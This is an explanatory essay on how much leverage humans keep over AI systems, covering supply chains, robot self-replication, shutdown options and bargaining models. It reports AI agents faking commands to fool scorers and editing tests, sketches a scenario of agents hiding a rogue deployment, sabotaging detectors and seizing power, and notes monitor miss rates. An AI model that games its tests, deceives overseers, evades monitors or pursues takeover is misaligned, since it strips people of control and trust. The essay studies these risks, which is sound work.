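If the chipmaker TSMC closed tomorrow, every copy of every AI model could keep running. A loss of cooling would affect them quickly because servers produce so much heat. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large fridge could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the IEA compares its heat to that of 30 gas boilers.

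Electricity companies may also lose some of their ability to shut down data centres. Grid connections take a long time, so American developers are starting to build gas-fired power stations beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site power by 2030, mostly in the United States. A utility can disconnect a data centre from the grid, but it can't switch off the owner's turbines. To stop those, someone would have to cut the gas supply or enter the site.

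A narrow supply chain gives leverage mainly to the people who run it. An engineer at TSMC or a grid operator in Virginia has some direct leverage over AI, while a schoolteacher in Ghana has leverage only if a government acts for her.

### What AI would need to run without people

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone that would mark the end of this hold. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The definition covers machinery as well as models, so AI systems clever enough to run a power station would not qualify without the robots to do it.

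To keep running, the systems would first need robots to repair turbines, cables and the buildings that house the chips. They could fit more copies on the same hardware for a while by making their code more efficient, but they would eventually need new chips, and therefore mines and factories. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says AI clearly couldn't do this when she wrote, but she thinks it might be able to within five years and probably will within ten, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate their own production.

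The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree mainly about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. They can walk and dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their software. Lee also doubts the hardware. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would cost too much to keep.

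Suppose factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots in one year and doubled production every year after that. If none wore out, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. This fits Lee's estimate that going from a good prototype to robots in such numbers would take 10 to 20 years. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast factories could expand than about whether today's robots are good enough to count as that prototype.

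Lee's other objection is about unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies can profit by training AI systems on what those workers know, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is strongest for chip factories, where each new plant is worth a great deal. It is weaker for jobs such as pulling a cable through a crawl space, because these are scattered across the world and automating them would save little money. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with a person who does the last 1% of the job.

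### Robots that build robots

If robots could do that last 1%, their numbers might grow very quickly. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages: AI systems direct human workers, robots then replace the workers, and eventually microscopic machines do the building.

In the stage of AI-directed labour, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system tells them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, firms might be run three times as well, and the manual workforce might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

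AI systems would need more human manual labor at this stage than they do now, which ought to strengthen people's position. But an AI system that gives instructions through an earpiece can replace an experienced electrician with almost anyone who can use basic tools. In Emerson's terms, the system would depend heavily on workers as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, so they would have to act together to use their leverage.

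Once robots could do all the work, the growth of industry would depend on how quickly robots and factories could produce more of themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. If they had put all of that value into new buildings and machines, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could shorten this to roughly a year, although they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

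Growth would also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it doubles after every three, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. At one doubling a year, this would take nine years.

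They call this a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions than usual. The calculation fails if one essential kind of machinery remains slow to build, because robots need factories to work in. It also assumes that AI systems can already control a robot as well as a person controls a body, which Cotra and Lee dispute. Still, it shows that human manual labor could go from essential to unnecessary within a few years once robots were good enough, which might leave little time to negotiate. Governments would also have a motive to hurry, since a leading country might outgrow the rest of the world in this way, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

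### Working for an AI system

An AI system doesn't have to wait for robots if people will do the work, and the simplest way to get people to do it is to pay them. A technician who replaces a failed power supply in a data centre is paid to follow work orders. He usually doesn't know whose programs run on the server and has no reason to ask.

Cotra points out that AI systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. She thinks they might even take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Human history supports this view. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for most of their wealth, but kept control by punishing those who resisted and breaking up attempts to organise.

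She guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. No AI system could bribe or threaten that many in secret. If automation cut the number to a few thousand, a small group of frightened or willing people could be enough to keep the systems running. But tens of millions of people are also very hard to organise, and most would have to know something was wrong before they had a reason to stop work. Lee thinks AI systems could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

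### Stopping an AI system that has spread

In an emergency, people might use force instead of withholding their work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways to use force for the research organisation RAND. He assumes a worst case in which an AI system has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintenance and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

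The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates a sudden high voltage in wires. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection.

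The electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the electricity grid while shielded or backed-up AI systems survived, leaving people less able to fight those systems.

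Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Large network operators could withdraw the routes that traffic follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the internet's address book could turn them off. Nine are American. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses without the address book.
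- Crews could disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry the traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and cutting off the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of cables, would disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

None of these would delete any copies of the AI system. People would have to search for the copies without the internet, while banks, emergency services and traffic control also struggled without it.

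The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove copies of the rogue system. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal processing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has shown that they would. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control.

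These poor verdicts apply to an AI system that is already running almost everywhere. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, and says that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably work better when people know where the system is running. Vermeer and Heitzenrater add in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. Vermeer's study is therefore a strong argument for acting early, while the system is still running in only a few buildings.

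### What switching off costs people

People also depend on AI systems, so carrying out a threat to switch them off would harm people too. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but hospitals, banks and shops need the computing they provide. Cutting the power to a whole data centre could stop an AI agent, but it could also take down a payroll system that has nothing to do with AI.

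AI needs electricity, and the IEA reports that it already helps to monitor power grids and transformers so that fewer of them fail. If grid operators came to rely on it fully, switching it off could cause blackouts just when engineers needed a working grid. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Their shareholders would also oppose a long shutdown, as would any government that feared falling behind a rival.

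A pause may also harm people more than it harms the AI system. An agent can resume its work after a month, but hospital patients can't wait that long for care. The agent loses something only if the delay matters to its goals or if people might never restart it.

Smaller kill switches cause much less disruption. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the passwords and other credentials that the agent needs. A firm could use it to stop a faulty purchasing agent without closing the warehouse, but the firm has to know which agent is at fault.

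### Cotra's August scenario

In a scenario that Cotra published in August 2026 after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, nobody pulls the plug because nobody knows there is a reason to. It has four steps:

1. AI agents set up a hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, which means that they run on its computers without its knowledge or control.
2. They sabotage the systems meant to detect them, and bring newer and more capable models into the group.
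3. The company hands more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls how the company runs and how it trains future models.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize power by force.

Throughout, people keep making the chips, paying the electricity bills and repairing the servers. The agents don't need robots, bribes or stolen hardware, because the staff believe they are working for an ordinary company. Humans could still stop the operation by cutting the power, but they wouldn't know that they should.

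Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. She considers the July attack a large jump from the misbehaviour known half a year earlier, when single agents edited tests or peeked at answers. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. They did this to fool an automated scorer, but the same trick would mislead a person reading the record.

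One reader of the scenario asked how the agents would take power. The reader listed possibilities such as advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological weapons, most of which seemed out of reach within six months. Another reader replied that Cotra's six months covered only the hidden deployment. That answers the objection about timing, but the takeover itself still depends on how much control governments give to AI systems.

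Another reader doubted that the July agents were "rogue" in any deep sense, since they were trying hard to complete a task and hiding information helped. This is a serious objection, because an agent whose only aim is to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep running afterwards. Cotra's scenario requires agents with longer-lasting aims, and the July attack is weak evidence of such aims, even though some agents sacrificed their own results for the group.

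Her second step would also be hard for the agents. They would have to keep winning over newer models that the company had trained separately, and hide their use of chips that every team in the company wants. An unexplained chip shortage could expose them, though OpenAI missed a similar clue in July, when its agents overloaded an internal service.

### Having a switch, knowing when to use it and affording it

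*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), published on US Representative Ted Lieu's website in August, cites the July attack as a reason to build a kill switch. But OpenAI was already able to stop its agents, and a second switch would not have helped it notice them.

Detection is still unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested an AI monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight of them every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time.

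One remedy is to pause AI activity before anyone is sure there is a problem. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This discourages them from waiting for proof, but agents running 50 times as fast as people would still have the equivalent of 25 hours to work. The company aims to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

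No government has a comparable switch for the whole industry. *AI governance to avoid extinction* uses the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats it as something countries would have to build together. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Officials could then stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences, without finding every data centre. But the chips would have to resist tampering, and countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all advanced AI chips.

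A government with such a switch would still have to decide when the danger justified using it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which people playing senior US security officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to work out what was happening before they could recommend a response.

Suppose a shutdown costs C, an AI system would cause harm H if it were dangerous, and a shutdown would prevent all of that harm. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, shutting it down is worthwhile on average when:

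pH > C

If the danger from an AI system would cause $5 trillion in harm and shutting the system down would cost $50 billion, officials should shut it down once they think the danger is more than 1% likely. If growing dependence raises the cost to $1 trillion, they should wait until they think the danger is more than 20% likely. A misaligned system could therefore avoid shutdown without disabling the switch if people's dependence on it grew faster than their suspicion. Permanent loss of control would raise the harm far above $5 trillion and justify acting on much weaker evidence, but officials would then have to order a very costly shutdown knowing that the danger was probably not real.

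People can make an AI shutdown less disruptive by preparing for it. A city that buys AI services from several developers can stop one model and keep the others running, provided they don't share the same fault. A hospital that works without AI for one day a month would keep its staff in practice and learn which departments couldn't cope with a shutdown.

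## Bargaining from weakness and relying on goodwill

A hospital whose staff can still work without AI has some power to refuse it. People could lose even that if AI systems did all the work, ran the power stations and could defend their own hardware. Long before anyone built a computer, philosophers were asking what protects people who cannot resist.

### Hobbes and Hume on weakness

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. A king has to sleep, and he eats food that other people cook. Everyone therefore has some reason to fear everyone else, and so to accept a government that keeps the peace.

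The argument depends on facts about human bodies. A king has only one body and has to sleep, whereas an AI system could run in many data centres at once and would never need to sleep. People could harm it as long as they could reach its hardware, but they might not always be able to.

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or harm us. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because we could take whatever they had whenever we liked. In his view, people keep rules about property because everyone gains from them, and humans would gain nothing by keeping such rules with creatures that had to obey anyway.

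If AI systems became strong enough, humans would be like Hume's creatures and could hope only for gentle treatment. Hume's own example suggests that they could not rely on it. He wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to see Native Americans as such creatures, and that they then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice.

Many philosophers deny that justice rests on mutual advantage, among them Allen Buchanan in a 1990 article and Martha Nussbaum in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Their main objection is that the theory is wrong about people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. Suppose a man with a severe mental disability inherits a house, and his neighbours take it. On Hume's account they have been unkind, but it is hard to see how they have been unjust. A defender of Hume can answer that the man's relatives would object, so the neighbours still have a reason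 to leave the house alone. But then robbing him would stop being unjust once his relatives died, and if anything it seems worse then. The critics conclude that we owe people justice because of what they are, regardless of whether they can help or harm us.

If the critics are right, an AI system that understood justice would owe it even to humans who had no leverage, but it might still not act justly. Bales mentions the possibility that any system able to seize power could also reflect on moral reasons and so come to care about people, but he sets it aside. A system could understand a moral reason without acting on it, just as a swindler may understand why his victim wants to keep her savings and still take them.

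### How much humans could keep

Hume's creatures have no power to resist, but many weak parties have a little. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a way to work out how much that power is worth. James Fearon, a political scientist, asked why countries fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them.

Let everything at stake between AI and humans be worth 1. If they fought, the AI would win and take everything with probability p, and fighting would cost it c. War is therefore worth p − c to the AI on average, and it will accept any peaceful deal that gives it at least that much. The most humans can keep is the rest:

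1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c

By the same calculation, humans would win with probability 1 − p but lose h by fighting, so they will accept any deal that leaves them at least 1 − p − h. Every division between these two limits is better for both sides than fighting.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Cost of fighting to the AI (c) | Most that humans could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
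| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hume's creatures are in the bottom row. If the two sides were dividing the world's land, a share of 0.015 would give humans an area slightly larger than Saudi Arabia. If everyone alive moved there, it would be nearly three times as crowded as Bangladesh.

Even that is the most humans could hope for, because it assumes that they get everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the damage to humans from a war exceeded 1% of what was at stake, humans would do better to surrender everything than to fight. An AI that knew this could offer them almost nothing.

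When defeat is nearly certain, what humans can keep depends almost entirely on how much damage they can do to the AI. Raising that damage from 0.005 to 0.2 increases their best deal fourteenfold, although they would still lose 99 wars in 100. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) suggests a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI attacked. This could harm an AI system a great deal and humans fairly little, since most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips. But the threat would matter only to a system that wanted more chips than it already had, and a system capable of winning a war might also find a way to disable the device first.

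### Why the two sides might fight anyway

In Fearon's model there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war. Wars still happen, mainly because the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep the deal. In a January 2026 paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. Each will then insist on at least 60%, and no split can give both sides that much. Countries that have fought before have some idea of each other's strength, but humans and AI would have no earlier war to learn from, and an AI's scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting who would win. Goldstein adds that humans may be overconfident because many doubt that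 a program could ever be a real opponent, and that both sides would have reasons to bluff.

A deal is also hard to keep if one side is growing stronger. Suppose AI systems would have a 30% chance of winning a war against humans this year and a 90% chance next year. The two sides divide resources worth 1 each year, the winner of a war this year takes everything in both years, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. If humans fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 1.35. If they make peace, the AI systems might let them have all of this year's resources. But next year the AI systems could expect 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.85, from a war, so humans could get at most 0.15 in a deal, for a total of 1.15 over the two years. Humans would therefore do better to fight now, even if the AI systems offered them everything this year.

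The AI systems could promise to be generous next year as well, and they might even mean it, but by then they would gain from breaking the promise and nobody could make them keep it. They might also foresee a human attack and strike first. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose only to 50%, humans could get up to 0.55 next year and 1.55 in total, so peace would be possible. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting a deal if power shifts gradually. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability and about AI systems that improve themselves.

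Countries have started wars to stop rivals from becoming more powerful. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could use it to build a weapon. He recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would also give humans less reason to attack first.

Some deals would change which side is stronger. If an AI system agreed to an off switch, it would become weaker and could expect worse terms in every later negotiation. Humans would face the same problem if they agreed to let the AI improve itself. A compromise doesn't help much, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

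Goldstein also doubts that humans and AI systems could keep a war limited. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centres may be in human towns. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over a border. The territory would give them something to lose, but they could also use it to build power stations and weapons out of sight.

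All of this assumes two sides of roughly comparable strength. A reader of the paper's online introduction, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, objected that you can't negotiate with a hurricane, and that bargaining theory would be a small part of ants' efforts to survive humans. Goldstein concedes in the paper itself that such models do not apply to people stepping on anthills.

### Contract and property rights for AI

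Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to make peace more profitable by giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

An AI system is currently its owner's property. A company whose model develops unwanted goals can delete or retrain it, and the police would help the company if the model resisted. A system that understood this would have a reason to disable humans before they could stop it. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with made-up payoffs, where "attack" includes both deleting a model and starting a war.

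| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

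A law against deleting AI systems might not help either. Suppose humans respected the law but still made the AI work for them. The AI would need a payoff of more than 1,000 from obeying them, or it would do better to fight. Humans would need more than 3,000 from its work, or they would do better to leave it alone, and then it would attack them. The two payoffs must therefore total more than 4,000. That is possible if one side's unopposed attack is worth 5,000, but if it is worth 3,999, no version of the law can work. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, since every benefit it gave the AI would leave them worse off.

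Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI system sells people a vaccine formula in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

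They leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if discounting is too steep, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction g of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − g), which is more than 5,000 only if g is above 0.9994. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the two sides would have to trade at least 66 times a year to meet that condition, which should be easy in an economy with billions of transactions.

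The same formula shows why it matters that human labour may lose its value. If each trade yields 0.05% less than the one before, all future trade is worth 6,000, which is enough to make peace the better choice for the AI. With a decline of 0.1% per trade, that total falls to 3,000 and the AI does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if humans had nothing left to offer.

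Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep humans and AI trading even after AI is better at everything, but this depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI system that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people can do this without using chips that could be finding primes. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for the energy they need to live, and it would do better to take that energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein point out that a very capable system might end the shortage by building fusion reactors.

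Comparative advantage guarantees only that trade brings some gain. To prevent an attack, trade has to give the AI more than it could seize, and a few cents' worth of server maintenance may not be enough.

Even if trade is worth more than attacking, fear could cause a war, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. If future trade were worth 6,000 to each side, either would do better to attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 50%. At 5,100, a 10% chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that passing the law would itself help, by showing AI systems that humans intended to cooperate.

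They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were trading partners and still went to war in 1914. In both examples, the two sides were human and neither could easily do without the other permanently.

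Contract rights could also make the danger worse. An AI system might trade peacefully for ten years, spend its earnings on becoming stronger, and then attack when humans could no longer hurt it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems duties along with the rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving themselves without human oversight. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Once a system had money and contracts to lose, courts could punish it for breaking these rules.

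The proposal is most useful for AI systems in something like Bales's middle range, which are strong enough to be dangerous but still have something to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein think the law would make no difference for much stronger systems.

### Setting AI systems against one another

Hume describes women as a weaker group that did better than his imaginary creatures. He thought that men were strong enough to keep women in subjection if they stayed united, but that women could usually break up the alliance by winning men over. Humans might try something similar with AI systems.

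Suppose two rival AI systems each have 45% of the world's military strength, humans have the other 10%, and any side with more than half would win. Any two of the three could defeat the third, so human support would be worth as much as that of either AI system. If the systems had 60% and 30%, human support would be worth nothing, because the stronger system could win alone.

The humans would also have to avoid helping one AI system destroy the other, because that would leave them with 10% against a system with 45%. They would do better to keep both rivals in existence and support whichever was weaker, as Britain often tried to do with the powers of continental Europe.

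Small countries between great powers have had mixed results. Siam lost territory to Britain and France but kept its independence, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Poland's neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria were often rivals, but they divided the country among themselves in three stages, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state.

AI systems would have a reason to divide up what humans have, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland, if fighting one another would be damaging and taking from humans would be easy. They would also need to trust one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that humans cannot. For instance, one system might let another inspect its weights to check that it intends to keep a promise. Humans cannot offer such proof, so an AI system might prefer another AI system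 as an ally even if humans offered better terms.

Bales thinks cooperation among AI systems would depend partly on whether humans had anything to offer an ally. Shared goals would also matter, as they did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and so would a shared threat such as a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player in their game, reasoning that millions of copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate.

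Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they have more trouble coordinating. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people face one man with six bullets. They could easily overpower him, but only if they coordinate. Goldstein would also give AI systems some rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with other AI systems. This might keep AI systems from uniting, but AI systems loyal to rival governments could make wars between those governments more dangerous.

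Variety also has a drawback, because inspectors would have to check each design separately for faults. A war between AI systems could also kill a great many people even if neither side wanted to harm them, as wars between armies kill farmers.

Humans would be in a much better position if some of the systems cared about them. Bales suggests that such systems might set up safeguards to protect people from the others. People would not need to offer the caring systems anything in return.

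### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build something like a mother's concern for her baby into AI. In 2025, he used a mother and baby as his example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. A baby has no money or allies and could not hurt its mother, but it can get her out of bed at night by crying.

In Emerson's terms, the baby has power over its mother because she wants it to be well. Prisoners on hunger strike use the same kind of power. They can pressure a government only if the government, or someone it answers to, cares whether they die.

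But the baby influences its mother without controlling her, at least in Dennett's sense, because it cannot steer her into whatever state it wants. It can get milk and company, but it cannot choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination, and a good mother overrules it many times a day. If AI systems treated humans this way, people might be safe and comfortable but decide very little.

Hinton returned to the idea at the Ai4 conference in August 2026, saying that developers must make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He thought this might be possible because humans are still in control.

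This is a demanding condition, and a simple model shows when it is necessary. Suppose an AI system values each unit of resources it uses at 1 and each unit people use at w. If w is less than 1, the system will keep everything it can, because it values its own use of each unit more than people's use. It would give up resources only if w were above 1, which is what Hinton asks for.

The system would need much less concern for people to leave them a share if extra resources mattered less to it the more it had. Suppose the value it places on each side's share rises with the logarithm of that share, and it gives people's share a weight of w relative to its own. It will then leave people w/(1 + w) of everything. With w at 0.01, people would get about 1% without having to threaten anyone, which is not far below the 1.5% they could get by bargaining with an AI that had a 99% chance of winning a war.

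Hinton does not think current AI systems have this concern. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports him saying in September that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them. He gave the example of an AI system asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But he added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that would be the way to get things done.

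In November, he told Channel 4 News that there was a significant chance that AI would exterminate humanity. He thinks people could still do a lot to prevent this but are putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared a panel with Hinton at the 2026 conference, disagrees with his approach. She objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" and described AI as a powerful tool, which is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. A year earlier she had criticised the maternal comparison, telling CNN that she wanted AI to preserve human dignity and agency. This criticism is stronger, because a mother can love her baby without giving it much dignity or agency. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise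 the term "artificial general intelligence", is closer to Hinton. According to Egan, he thinks that the agents behind the summer's break-ins were amoral rather than evil, and that developers need to instil morals in AI.

Neither Hinton nor Goertzel has shown how to reliably make an AI system care about people, and training that rewards caring behaviour could produce Cotra's sycophant as easily as her saint. Maternal care is also selective. A mother devoted to her own child may do nothing for a stranger's, and an AI system with strong maternal instincts might likewise care for its own copies rather than for humans.

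### Sparrow's kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks superintelligence would be a disaster even if developers succeeded in making it care about people and treat them well. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets, even with a kind owner.

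He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to take the other's interests into account, even if it never does. A slave whose master never gives an order is still not free, because he can do as he likes only while his master lets him. A superintelligence that could overrule any human decision would dominate people in this sense, even if it never overruled one.

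Bales agrees that this kind of domination is likely if AI systems gain as much power as he assumes, though he focuses on cases in which they use that power. The one exception he allows is that AI systems might create institutions that limit their own power over humans.

Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, defends the view that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God seriously challenges Sparrow. Many religious people believe that God could interfere in any choice they make, and few of them think of themselves as slaves. But they usually also believe that God is perfectly good and cannot change. Developers could not promise either about an imperfectly trained system that might later retrain itself.

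A sick person might reasonably accept a kind master in return for a cure, and nearly everyone would prefer a kind master to extinction. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest while people can still choose not to build a superintelligence. If even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, making AI friendly does not fully address the danger.

Pettit's remedy for domination is to make power answerable through laws and courts that the powerful cannot ignore. A court can take a child away from cruel parents because the police are stronger than the parents. To protect people from a superintelligence in the same way, someone would have to be strong enough to restrain it. If other AI systems were the only ones strong enough, people would have to rely on the goodwill of those systems instead.

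## How the loss-of-control literature treats a loss with no way back

People who depended entirely on the goodwill of AI systems might still be healthy, comfortable and even rich. Whether they would count as having lost control depends on the definition, and laws and official reports use very different ones.

### Definitions in law and official reports

The European Union has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control, in the Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote it as covering the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording would cover a loss that lasted one afternoon, although the Code is meant for risks that could significantly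 affect the EU market.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", including cases where losing control of a model causes death or bodily injury. Here too, the loss of control can be temporary.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many definitions of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research. One comes from a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Read literally, that definition applies whenever an AI system departs from a rule its operators have set.

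Scientific reports tend to define loss of control much more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had required "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording explicitly includes losses that people could reverse, but only at extreme cost.

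The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, also used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" in 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It adds the concern that developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so human staff may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

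The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would count under some of these definitions but not others.

| Definition | Can a temporary loss count? | The July attack | People who are alive but have no leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes | Yes, on a literal reading | Only if they have also lost one of those abilities |
| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | Yes | Only if it caused a death or injury | Only if somebody dies or gets hurt |
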